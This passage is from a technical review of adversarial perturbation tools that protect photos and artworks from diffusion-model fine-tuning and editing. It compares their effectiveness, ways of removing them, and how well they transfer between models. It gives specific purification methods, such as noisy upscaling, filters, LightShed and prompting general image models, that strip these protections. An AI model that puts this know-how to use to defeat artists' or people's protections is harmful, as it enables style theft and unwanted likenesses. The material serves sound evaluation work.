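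The similarity score ignores pictures without a face, so readers need to consider the two measures together. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, multiply the similarity by the share of pictures that contain a face. Calculated from the averages for the training caption, this combined score falls from 0.59 without protection to 0.12 with ASPL on VGGFace2, but only from 0.61 to about 0.35 on CelebA-HQ. Le and colleagues suspect that the perturbations have a weaker combined effect on CelebA-HQ because its photos are too alike in pose and quality. With twice the default perturbation budget, ASPL did about as well on CelebA-HQ as it had on VGGFace2 with the default, but the changes were easier to see.

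In a user study, 40 people looked at six generated pictures of each person in VGGFace2, with and without protection. Protection reduced the average number of good-quality pictures from 4.72 to 0.42, and the average number showing the right person from 3.70 to 1.16. People still recognized the person in about a fifth of the protected pictures, though most of those were of poor quality. That may be enough protection against convincing fakes, but it is less reassuring for someone who doesn't want to appear in generated pictures at all.

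Le and colleagues also tried pulling all the photos toward one target image, which should stop perturbations from canceling as they did in the toy example. This barely worked. On VGGFace2, the targeted version of ASPL left the similarity at 0.57, compared with 0.63 for unprotected photos. Park and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason. Let $r$ be the model's denoising error on the protected photo, written as a grid of numbers, and $r_t$ its error on the target image. The squared distance between them is

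$$\|r - r_t\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\langle r, r_t\rangle + \|r_t\|^2$$

Minimizing this distance also tends to shrink $\|r\|^2$, which is the loss the adversary wants to minimize. When Park and colleagues kept only the part that pushes in the target's direction, their combined score fell to 0.069. Minimizing the whole distance gave 0.360, which is not much below the 0.406 for unprotected photos.

### When the adversary changes the model or caption

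The results above are for a protector who knows which model and caption the adversary will use. Le and colleagues consider this realistic, because few good image models were open at the time and people tend to keep the default caption.

The perturbations worked about as well when the attacker used a different version of Stable Diffusion from the one they were computed on. Perturbations computed on version 1.4 left no detectable face in 62% of the pictures from version 2.1, with a similarity of 0.31, almost the same as when the versions matched. They did slightly better against version 2.0. Using versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 in turn as the surrogate raised the share of version 2.0 pictures with no detectable face from 70% to 79%. These models are all close relatives, so the results are weak evidence about models with a different design. The paper also shows spoiled pictures from Astria, a commercial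 personalization service, but gives no scores for them.

Changing the caption had a larger effect. When the adversary replaced "sks" with "t@t", the share of pictures without a face fell from 63% to 34%, although the similarity stayed low at 0.30. *Disrupting Diffusion* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) repeated this test and found a share of 60%, so it is uncertain how much protection is lost.

In another test, the adversary trained with the caption "a dslr portrait of sks person" and then asked for "a photo of sks person". 7% of these pictures lacked a face, but the similarity was 0.15, so the model drew clear pictures of someone else. Le and colleagues count this as a success. But they did not train a model on unprotected photos with the same caption, and such a model might also have drawn a stranger. When the prompt repeated the training caption, the similarity was 0.37 on VGGFace2 and 0.51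 on CelebA-HQ.

The adversary can also choose which parts of the model to train. Le and colleagues fine-tuned both the denoiser and the text encoder, which turns captions into numbers. Song, Lou and colleagues (2024) say in *Anti-Reference* that home users normally don't train the text encoder, and that Anti-DreamBooth then protects much less. They support this with example pictures, and they were promoting a rival method. But in their own tests without text encoder training, SimAC, an improved version of Anti-DreamBooth, still cut the similarity from 0.287 to 0.051.

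### Mixing clean and protected photos

Anyone who starts using Anti-DreamBooth today probably has older, unprotected photos online. Le and colleagues simulated this by replacing some of the adversary's four protected photos with clean ones. These are the results for the training caption.

| Protected photos | Clean photos | No face, VGGFace2 | Similarity, VGGFace2 | No face, CelebA-HQ | Similarity, CelebA-HQ |
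|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 | 26% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 | 19% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 | 13% | 0.65 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |

On VGGFace2, Anti-DreamBooth lowered the similarity by 0.30 when all the photos were protected. One clean photo removed a third of that reduction, two left a reduction of only 0.10, and three left almost none. Le and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the defense as still effective when half the photos are protected.

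A stronger perturbation loses less of its effect when some photos are unprotected. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEAL, which changes only 5% of the pixel positions in a photo and searches for the positions where changes do the most damage. It left no detectable face in 93% of generated pictures when all the photos were protected, 88% when three quarters were, and 69% when half were.

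Both tests probably overstate the protection, because their adversary mixes protected and clean photos without sorting them. A real adversary who finds four clean photos can leave the protected ones out. Sorting them may not be hard, since *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the perturbations often leave visible stripes and are easy to filter out. Protecting new photos therefore does little for a person with years of clean ones online. It helps most when few clean photos exist, as with a child whose parents have never posted any, or when an adversary needs recent pictures because the person's appearance has changed.

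Le and colleagues suggest that every social media platform could apply the protection automatically, with lawmakers' support. This would also cover photos that friends upload.

### What SimAC and DisDiff changed

SimAC and DisDiff keep the alternating scheme but change how the computer searches for the perturbation. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *SimAC* that many of Anti-DreamBooth's steps have almost no effect. Anti-DreamBooth picks noise levels at random, and at high levels the gradient is close to zero because heavy noise hides the fine detail that the perturbation alters. SimAC samples five noise levels at a time and discards the range around the one with the weakest gradient, until only a narrow useful range remains. It also pushes the protected photo's features away from the original's in the denoiser layers that handle texture. During fine-tuning, the model learns to connect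 the caption word "sks" with the face region. DisDiff, from Liu, An and colleagues, adds a loss term that weakens this connection. It also takes larger steps at low noise levels, where the gradient is more informative.

SimAC and DisDiff both reported large gains over Anti-DreamBooth for portraits of people in VGGFace2. With the "dslr portrait" prompt, SimAC raised the share of pictures without a face from 77% to 96% and lowered the similarity from 0.23 to 0.11. DisDiff raised the share from 72% to 95% and lowered the similarity from 0.27 to 0.06. But with the training caption, SimAC left the similarity unchanged at about 0.3, and DisDiff was only slightly better than Anti-DreamBooth on CelebA-HQ.

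Tests by other researchers give a less clear ranking. In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) compared eight methods, including SimAC and both of Le and colleagues' algorithms, and found that none was best on every measure. They also found that results varied widely from person to person, and attribute this mainly to DreamBooth's sensitivity to the training photos.

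In Park and colleagues' test, the adversary used LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photos from CelebA-HQ. Anti-DreamBooth lowered the similarity only from 0.45 to 0.33, and just 5% of the pictures lacked a face. In an appendix, Le and colleagues had reported a similarly weak result with the same model and dataset, a drop from 0.53 to 0.36. PhotoGuard computes its perturbation without accounting for fine-tuning, yet it lowered the similarity to 0.18 in Park and colleagues' test. It took about 4 seconds per photo, compared with 92 for Anti-DreamBooth. Simulating the adversary's training is therefore not always worth the extra computation.

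## How easily can the protections be removed?

An adversary can remove the perturbation from a protected picture before training on it, which researchers call *purification*. In tests by other groups, purification undid most of the protection from Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. It has also become easier. The first methods required some knowledge of diffusion models, while later tests used ordinary photo filters and general image models that follow plain-language requests.

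### Adding noise and reconstructing the picture

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known method for removing the protections, as a defense for image classifiers. It cleans adversarial perturbations from each picture before it reaches the classifier. DiffPure first mixes random noise into the picture, enough to hide the perturbation but not the main shapes. A diffusion model trained on clean pictures then removes the noise step by step, much as it would when generating a picture from scratch. An adversary can use the same method to clean a protected artwork before training on it.

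The first step is

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where $x$ is the protected picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of the signal's variance that remains.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models. The full range is 2, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 0.063. If noise is added so that 90% of the signal variance remains, every value shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, and the perturbation falls to 0.060. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.316, which is about five times the remaining perturbation, so a single pixel contains almost no information about how the protector changed it.

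This per-pixel ratio explains only part of the effect. The perturbation's small changes all push the picture's code in the same direction, while random noise mostly cancels out. Noise alone leaves the pattern in place. A linear detector built for that pattern could add up the evidence from all 786,432 values of a 512-by-512-pixel picture, and the perturbation would then stand out at about 167 times the standard deviation of the noise ($\sqrt{786{,}432} \times 0.060/0.316$, before rounding).

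The rest of the effect comes from the model's training on clean images. When the model removes the noise, it fills in detail that a clean image would probably have. Protective patterns are rare in clean images, so the model tends to leave them out.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first shows that adding noise shrinks the statistical difference between clean and perturbed pictures until the two groups match, so enough noise will hide any perturbation. The second puts an upper bound on how far the reconstructed picture can be from the clean original. The bound is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise, because noise also destroys parts of the picture that the model must then guess. Since the bound is lowest with no noise, the theorem gives a reason not to add too much, but it doesn't prove that purification brings the picture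 closer to the original. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, found that the purification method DiffPure left some of the perturbation behind when it added little noise, and altered the lines and points of detailed artworks when it added more. That damage matters because copying a painter requires the brushstrokes, whereas a classifier can still recognize a dog if the image loses some detail in the fur. The purification model also worked at 256 by 256 pixels, while Stable Diffusion usually trains on pictures at least twice as wide.

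Their solution, GrIDPure, cuts the picture into overlapping tiles, purifies each tile lightly and averages the overlaps. It then blends the result $\tilde{x}_i$ with the version from before the round, $x_i$, and repeats the process:

$$x_{i+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{x}_i + \gamma\,x_i$$

A larger $\gamma$ keeps more of the earlier version, so each round changes the picture less. GrIDPure's cleaned versions of AdvDM-protected pictures had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.92 to the unprotected originals, compared with 0.70 for DiffPure with less noise and 0.64 with more. GrIDPure took about two minutes per picture on a data-center graphics card, which is little time for an adversary who needs only a handful of pictures. Zhao and colleagues concede that it suits photographs and modern styles better than oil paintings, because it can remove the paint's texture along with the perturbation.

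Simpler processing sometimes worked too. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA on photographs of faces, AdvDM raised the FID of the generated pictures from 120 to 425, meaning that they differed much more from real ones. Blurring the protected photographs before training lowered the FID to 119, and JPEG compression lowered it to 130. For paintings, the FID fell less, from 251 with AdvDM to 218 after blurring and 211 after compression. FID doesn't directly measure whether the model drew the right person or imitated the right painter.

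### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's reply

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) targets Glaze and PhotoGuard using a side effect of their perturbations. Stable Diffusion can encode and decode an ordinary picture with little visible change, but a protected picture has a misleading code, so the decoded version looks different. When Cao and colleagues encoded and decoded a Monet protected by Glaze, the result moved toward Cubism, the style Glaze had used as its target.

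IMPRESS looks for a picture that changes little when the model encodes and decodes it, and that also stays close to the protected picture $x_p$:

$$\min_x\ \|x - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\|_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x_p) - p,\ 0)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder. The second term is the same kind of penalty on visible change that Glaze uses. The adversary can use the protected picture in place of the original, because the two look almost identical. They also need the encoder and decoder, which anyone can download with Stable Diffusion.

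Cao and colleagues reported that IMPRESS weakened both protections. Shan, Wu and colleagues, from the Glaze team, ran the code themselves and disagreed. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), they objected that the original tests used famous historical painters, such as Monet and Van Gogh, whom the stock model could already imitate. When they tried the method on two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had many visible flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth painting styles, even those of the historical painters Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, and it blurred the texture of artworks that Glaze had never altered.

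They also objected to the scoring. The original tests used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to check whether an imitation belonged to the right genre. A very poor Cubist painting is still Cubist, so this test can count an imitation as successful even if nobody would buy it. Shan and colleagues had themselves stopped using the measure in October 2023.

The objection about historical painters is serious, but the reply covers only four artists and relies on example pictures without ratings. It leaves open whether a better method would also work on living artists and whether people would accept the results. It also raises but doesn't answer the question of whether removing Glaze could violate the US law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

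### A test with four methods and human judges

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, addressed both points. They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists, five historical and five living. They chose living artists whose work Stable Diffusion 2.1 could not imitate from their names alone. For each artist, they protected 18 pictures, fine-tuned the model on them and generated pictures for ten prompts. They did this once without removing anything and once with each of four methods:

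- *Gaussian noising* adds random noise to the pictures before training and does nothing to remove it.
- *DiffPure* works as described above, but with a newer model that handles higher resolutions. Mist's developers had reported that Mist withstood DiffPure, but they had tested it with an older, low-resolution model.
- *Noisy upscaling* adds noise and then applies an AI upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail.
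- *IMPRESS++* extends IMPRESS. It also steers the model away from the look of the protected pictures and cleans up the finished imitations.

The Glaze team had already tested compressing protected pictures and then upscaling them, and found that Glaze held up. Noisy upscaling makes a small change to this method, adding noise instead of compressing. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler made the flaws from compression worse, but it could repair noise because its developers had trained it on noisy pictures. Neither noise nor upscaling removed the perturbation on its own, but together they left no visible trace of it.

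Five raters compared two imitations side by side, one from a model trained on the protected pictures and one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. They chose the imitation with the better quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. The score is the share of votes for the imitation from the protected pictures. A score of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a score near 0% means it almost always made the imitation worse. The table averages the quality and style scores over the ten artists.

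| Removal method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Gaussian noising | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |

Noisy upscaling worked best, with a median score across artists above 40% for each tool. Based on the averages in the table, it narrowed the gap between the starting score and 50% by more than 80% for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and by about 60% for Glaze. It worked about as well on living artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answers the Glaze team's main objection to IMPRESS. The more complicated IMPRESS++ did no better than DiffPure overall.

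The adversary can also try all four methods and keep the best picture for each prompt. When raters chose the best one, the average scores rose to between 54% and 58%. But if all the pictures were equally good and five raters voted at random on each, the most popular of four would still get an average of 3.6 votes out of five, or 72%. A score slightly above 50% therefore doesn't prove that the protection has no effect left, although a real adversary would also benefit from the choice.

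Hönig and colleagues used online workers as raters because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might notice flaws that these raters missed. But ordinary people also buy art, so an artist can still lose work to an imitation that satisfies them.

Careless voting is another concern. Answers in a pilot study were barely better than chance, and random votes push every score toward 50%, which makes a protection look weaker than it is. The team added attention checks and other controls, and their data suggest that the remaining error was small. When nobody had removed Mist, only 9% of the quality votes went to the imitations from protected pictures. Half of any random votes would have gone to those imitations, so at most 18% of the votes can have been random. If the same share was random for noisy upscaling, excluding those votes would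 lower its quality score against Mist only from 42.8% to about 41%.

Results also vary widely between artists. Noisy upscaling against Glaze got 12% of the quality votes and 30% of the style votes for one living artist, but 54% and 58% for another. It tended to fail for artists whose unprotected work the model also imitated poorly. Some artists are therefore much safer than the averages suggest, but artists can't use any of the tools to find out whether they are in that group.

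### Glaze's weakness without any removal

In the table, Glaze scored 26.5% before anyone tried to remove it, nearly twice the figure for Mist. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the Glaze team's own ratings that this score should have been at most 10%. That limit adds the roughly 4% of imitations of unprotected work that had failed to the roughly 6% of imitations of protected work that had succeeded, because imitations of protected work could win only in those cases.

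The likely cause is a different fine-tuning script. Hönig and colleagues chose a popular public script without regard to any of the protections. The script that the Glaze team shared with them used DreamBooth and Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the *Glaze* paper names version 2.1. The Glaze team's script also produced clearly worse imitations from unprotected art, which may explain part of the original success.

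This result is more worrying for artists than the removal tests, because an adversary can choose a different script without knowing that Glaze exists, whereas removing a perturbation has to be deliberate.

Both tools were updated after the study ended. Hönig and colleagues tried noisy upscaling against Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 on one cartoon-style artist's work, and the example pictures show close imitations. The new perturbations were also easier to see. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, designed to resist these attacks, but *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results from a remover trained on that version.

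Even a successful update to a protection leaves older pictures exposed. All the parts of noisy upscaling were available before the protections came out, so an adversary could have used it to remove the protections from the first day.

### Ordinary filters and photographs of faces

Hönig and colleagues tested Anti-DreamBooth on artworks, although its developers designed it for photographs of people. For photographs, Chen and colleagues found that filters without machine learning could undo much of the protection. They first applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar color. This smooths out small patterns on a cheek but keeps the edge between the face and the background. A second filter then sharpened the result using the structure of the original input. Both filters are standard functions in a free image-processing library.

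Chen and colleagues compared the filters with DiffPure and GrIDPure on four protections: Anti-DreamBooth, its successors SimAC and DisDiff, and HF-ADB. HF-ADB concentrates its perturbation in the most finely detailed parts of a photograph, which is meant to make it harder to remove.

The table gives results for one person in the VGGFace2 dataset and the prompt "a dslr portrait of sks person". Each cell gives the share of generated pictures without a detectable face, followed by the similarity of the remaining faces to the real person. Without protection, the figures were 13% and 0.44.

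| Protection | No removal | Filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90%, 0.19 | 30%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.50 | 20%, 0.41 |
| SimAC | 100%, no faces | 13%, 0.45 | 23%, 0.48 | 30%, 0.44 |
| DisDiff | 87%, 0.21 | 17%, 0.47 | 23%, 0.45 | 13%, 0.48 |
| HF-ADB | 13%, 0.45 | 10%, 0.43 | 17%, 0.45 | 26%, 0.44 |

Before any attempt to remove the protections, SimAC worked best with this prompt, and DisDiff did slightly worse than Anti-DreamBooth. After filtering, neither SimAC nor DisDiff gave any measurable protection. Each had a combined score (similarity multiplied by the share of pictures with a face) of 0.39, compared with 0.38 for unprotected photographs. Anti-DreamBooth kept part of its protection after filtering, with its score rising from 0.02 to 0.22. DiffPure raised the score to 0.35, removing nearly all of the protection.

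HF-ADB's fine ripples often remained visible after purification, as its developers had hoped. But they hardly disturbed the training even before purification, so they did little to protect the person in the photograph. Chen and colleagues then added the same idea to SimAC. The combination protected a second person well, but after DiffPure removed the protection, every generated picture contained a face.

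These figures come from 30 pictures per prompt, so the small differences between removal methods mean little. Chen and colleagues describe the same pattern for other people in the datasets, but most of their detailed scores cover one person. Purification still caused changes far larger than random variation would explain, and an adversary needs little time or hardware to run it. DiffPure took less than ten seconds per photograph and needed about 4 GB of graphics memory, which many home computers have.

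### Training a remover on the protection tool's own output

The methods described so far rely on general knowledge of what clean pictures look like. An adversary can also learn what a particular tool's perturbations look like. Artists need to run the tool, so an adversary can usually run it too. The adversary can then apply it to thousands of their own pictures and have a copy of each with and without the perturbation.

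Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a network on such pairs. The network takes in a picture and outputs an estimate of the perturbation alone. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the process, LightShed then subtracts this estimate $\hat{\delta}$ from the picture:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x_{\text{protected}} - \hat{\delta}$$

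The estimate doesn't have to be perfect. In the three-pixel example from the first section, the protector changed the pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 108, 142 and 208, which moved the code from −50 to −2. Suppose a remover who had never seen the original correctly guessed the direction of each change but estimated its size as 7 instead of 8. Subtracting the estimate would give 101, 149 and 201 and return the code to −44, undoing seven-eighths of the shift.

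LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures that Nightshade had altered and flagged no clean ones. The caption filter in the Nightshade team's own tests caught a far smaller share. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed removed Nightshade's perturbations effectively and worked against other tools, including Glaze. A single trained network could recognize pictures altered by several of these tools. A company with a similar tool could clean Nightshade's pictures and train on them, instead of leaving them out as Nightshade's developers had hoped.

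Building such a remover still takes machine-learning skill, many examples and time to train the network. The LightShed team also limits access to its own code, which, according to the project page, researchers must request by email and may use only for research. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the team wanted to let artists know they were still at risk and to work with others on better tools.

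### Asking a general image model to clean the picture

A year later, in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to general image models that had no special training for the task, along with a short request to remove the noise. Four of the models were open-weight, ranging from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer FLUX, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The adversary doesn't need to know which tool protected the picture or how it works, and with a commercial model they don't need their own graphics card either.

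Three of the six schemes in the study were watermarks, which help people identify a picture but don't stop a model from using it. A fourth, SIREN, marks an artist's pictures so that the artist can later show that someone trained a model on them. All the pictures generated by a model trained on the marked pictures were traceable, but the share fell to 1.6% when FLUX was used to clean the training pictures first.

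The remaining two schemes are more like the tools this report covers. One of them, UnGANable, protects photographs of faces from an older type of image generator, which has to find a code for a face before it can edit the face. The generator never reproduced the right person from the protected photographs, but it did so 63% of the time after simple smoothing and 48% of the time after DiffPure. Using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to remove the protection worked no better than smoothing, while using Stable Diffusion 3 raised the rate to 78%. Pleimling and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally better at removal, so a protection that works against today's models may fail as image generators improve.

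The other scheme, Mist, was tested on 19 paintings by Van Gogh, which an adversary used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. CLIP then classified the style of the generated pictures. With Mist in place, Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three classifications for only 1.3% of the pictures. INSIGHT, a specialized removal method guided by a photograph of the protected picture, raised this to 48.2%, while FLUX raised it to 74.6%.

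The top-three figure may overstate the recovery. Van Gogh was CLIP's *first* guess for only 4.1% of the pictures after FLUX had cleaned the paintings. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on unprotected paintings, so it is hard to tell how much of the protection remained. The comparison also relies on the kind of automated score that the Glaze team had criticized three years earlier.

Pleimling and colleagues also asked people to compare cat pictures. They protected sets of pictures with Mist, cleaned them with different methods, and used textual inversion to generate new ones from the cleaned sets. When judging how well the generated pictures showed a cat, participants preferred those based on GPT-4o's cleaned pictures to those based on LightShed's or noisy upscaling's in at least 87% of pairs. In more than 80% of pairs, they even preferred them to pictures generated from a set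 that had never been protected.

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist effectively. In this test, participants preferred the results from unprotected pictures to the results from pictures cleaned by LightShed in more than 85% of pairs, even though LightShed's developers had supplied a version trained for Mist. Good results on Nightshade therefore don't guarantee that a trained remover will work on every protection tool.

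But the same study found no significant difference between the results from unprotected pictures and those from pictures with Mist still in place. If Mist wasn't doing visible harm, then removing that harm can't explain why participants preferred GPT-4o's results. They may have liked its pictures better, and LightShed may have damaged pictures that were usable before. The study was also small, with fifteen people judging 100 pairs spread over five conditions, so it could easily have missed a real but moderate effect of Mist.

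The Van Gogh and UnGANable results are therefore the strongest evidence that general models can remove these protections. Pleimling and colleagues did not test Glaze or Nightshade. A model that makes every picture cleaner and more attractive could also remove the rough brushwork or odd proportions that an adversary wants to copy, and a study of cat pictures can't rule that out.

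## Do the protections work on models they were not designed for?

Protections often fail on models they were not designed for. An adversary can defeat one just by using a different model from the one the protector computed the perturbation on. This takes no skill, and the adversary need not know that the picture has a perturbation. Similarly, Hönig and colleagues weakened Glaze's protection by accident when they switched to another fine-tuning script. Protections mostly carry over between closely related models, such as two versions of Stable Diffusion, but they have had little effect on editors with a different design, including the main commercial ones.

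### Why a perturbation may not carry over

In the three-pixel example from the first section, the toy encoder computed $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$. The protector changed the pixels by $+8$, $-8$ and $+8$, which moved the code by 48. If the adversary's model instead uses the encoder $z' = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, the same changes move its code by $8 - 16 + 8 = 0$, so the protected picture gets the same code as the original. A perturbation computed for the second encoder would brighten all three pixels by 8 and move its code by 32, but it would not change the first encoder's code.

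Exact cancellation is a special case, but the effects nearly cancel in most large pictures when the encoders are unrelated. Take two linear encoders with weights of equal size and unrelated signs, and a picture with 786,432 values. A perturbation fitted to the first encoder would typically move the second encoder's code only about 1/887 as far as one fitted to the second. Real encoders are related, because developers train them on similar pictures and often build new models from old ones. Transfer is therefore a matter of degree, and it can work better in one direction than the other. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) found that perturbations computed on version 1 of Stable Diffusion carried over well to version 2, but not the other way round.

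An image editor that the perturbation was not designed for may also remove the protection. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the perturbation doesn't disturb an editor, the editor will rebuild the scene as an ordinary picture without the protective pattern. The adversary could then edit the new picture with any model, including the one the protector had targeted.

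### Moving from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues compared three settings, in which the adversary edits the picture with the model the protector used, edits it with a different model, or cleans it before editing. They tested six protections (PhotoGuard, AdvDM, Mist, SDS, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint), all computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255. The 2,100 tasks combined 42 pictures, mostly celebrity portraits, with ten instructions and five masks each. The mask marks the area the model should redraw.

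The table shows the FID between edits of the protected pictures and edits of the originals. A higher number means the protection changed the edits more. EditorClean is the team's own purification method.

| Protection | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.0 after EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 56.1 | 23.1 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 67.4 | 20.1 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 45.8 | 19.2 |
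| Mist | 71.8 | 68.0 | 28.2 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 67.5 | 31.3 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 40.6 | 20.8 |

Switching to version 2.0 lowered FID by only 3% to 14%. By PSNR, which compares pictures pixel by pixel, four of the six protections disrupted version 2.0 slightly more than the version they targeted. These results suggest that nearly all of the protection carried over between the two related versions, although the paper describes the small losses as an inherent weakness across models.

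The large gains came from deliberate purification. On version 2.0, EditorClean lowered FID by 49% to 70% and raised PSNR by about 3 to 5 decibels. A 3-decibel gain means the squared difference between pixels has halved. EditorClean also alters pictures that never had a perturbation, giving an FID of 18.7. Compared with that baseline, almost nothing remained of the protection from AdvPaint or DiffusionGuard.

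EditorClean uses FLUX, a transformer-based model with a different design from Stable Diffusion, and Zhao, Zhai and colleagues credit part of its success to this difference. But they also trained EditorClean to remove noise and added noise to each picture before cleaning it, so the experiment can't show how well an ordinary editor would clean a picture by accident.

These results all concern editing. The paper's fine-tuning tests also involved deliberate cleaning. In DreamBooth tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 59% of the generated pictures showed the right kind of object when the training pictures were unprotected, 24% when they were protected with PhotoGuard, and 61% after EditorClean had cleaned them. The adversary fine-tuned the same version that the protector had used, so this test doesn't measure the effect of a mismatch between models. There is less evidence on mismatch in fine-tuning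 than in editing, and much of it, such as the Anti-DreamBooth tests across versions of Stable Diffusion, comes from the protections' own developers.

### Editors with a different design

Many newer image editors process the picture in two ways. An encoder turns it into a latent code, as in Stable Diffusion, and a *vision-language model*, which accepts both images and text, processes it together with the user's instruction. A perturbation that distorts the latent code may not disrupt the vision-language model.

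Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiE-VL*, tested this on two such editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They computed two protections, AdvDM and EditShield, against Step1X-Edit's own encoder. An automated judge scored 200 edits from 0 to 10 for how well they followed the instruction and preserved the rest of the picture.

| Protection | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.85 | 9.29 |
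| AdvDM | 8.15 | 9.16 |
| EditShield | 8.78 | 9.29 |
| NullEdit | 5.70 | 8.42 |
| DiE-VL | 1.10 | 2.39 |

AdvDM and EditShield did almost nothing, even on the editor whose encoder they targeted. *NullEdit* (2026) and DiE-VL instead perturb the picture to mislead the editor's vision-language model. Both editors use Qwen2.5-VL, and DiE-VL worked on both without access to the parts that generate the picture. NullEdit worked much less well on Qwen-Image-Edit, so a shared component doesn't guarantee that a protection will transfer. The editors give Qwen2.5-VL different standing instructions and resize pictures differently, so DiE-VL varies the instructions and the resizing while it computes the perturbation.

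Zhao, Zhai and colleagues recomputed three older protections, PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist, against Step1X-Edit and found that they could disturb it after all. The FID between edits of protected and original pictures was 118 to 126. But the edits matched their prompts about as well as edits of unprotected pictures did, which may explain why a judge's scores for instruction-following would change little. The team also tested perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against five other editors, including GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. They reported edits as good as those of clean pictures, but supported this with two example pictures and no scores.

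### Commercial editors

In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested earlier protections on commercial image editors, as a comparison for their own method of making such editors refuse. In June 2026 they submitted 148 protected pictures to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. They had computed the perturbations on a small open-weight FLUX model, with a budget of 16/255.

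Two of the protections are designed to work in more than one fixed setup. BlurGuard shapes the perturbation's mix of coarse and fine patterns to make it harder to remove and more likely to work on other models. TDAE adds a penalty that discourages perturbations that depend on the quirks of one model. The table gives the share of edits that failed.

| Protection | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
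|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |

At best, TDAE stopped about one edit in seven. On Grok, the other protections stopped only three edits out of 148.

Even these rates may overstate how well the protections work. A vision-language model judged the results, and for most pictures it counted an edit as a failure if the editor ignored the instruction, made extra changes, lost the subject or lowered the quality. Editors sometimes fail in these ways on unprotected pictures too, but the table doesn't include a failure rate for those pictures. In the example pictures, the same perturbations spoil edits by the local FLUX model, so the protections were working on the model they were designed for.

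The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) separates transfer between related models from transfer to a different design. It credits several protections, including BlurGuard and AdvPaint, with transfer to a different design. BlurGuard's results on the commercial editors suggest that success on one unfamiliar design is weak evidence of success on another.

### Models that work directly on pixels

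Pixel-space diffusion models have no encoder and add and remove noise directly in the pixels. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked several models with and without encoders, then used them to edit the perturbed pictures. With a budget of 16/255, the perturbation raised FID from 45 to 226 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has an encoder, but by no more than 2 points on three pixel-space models.

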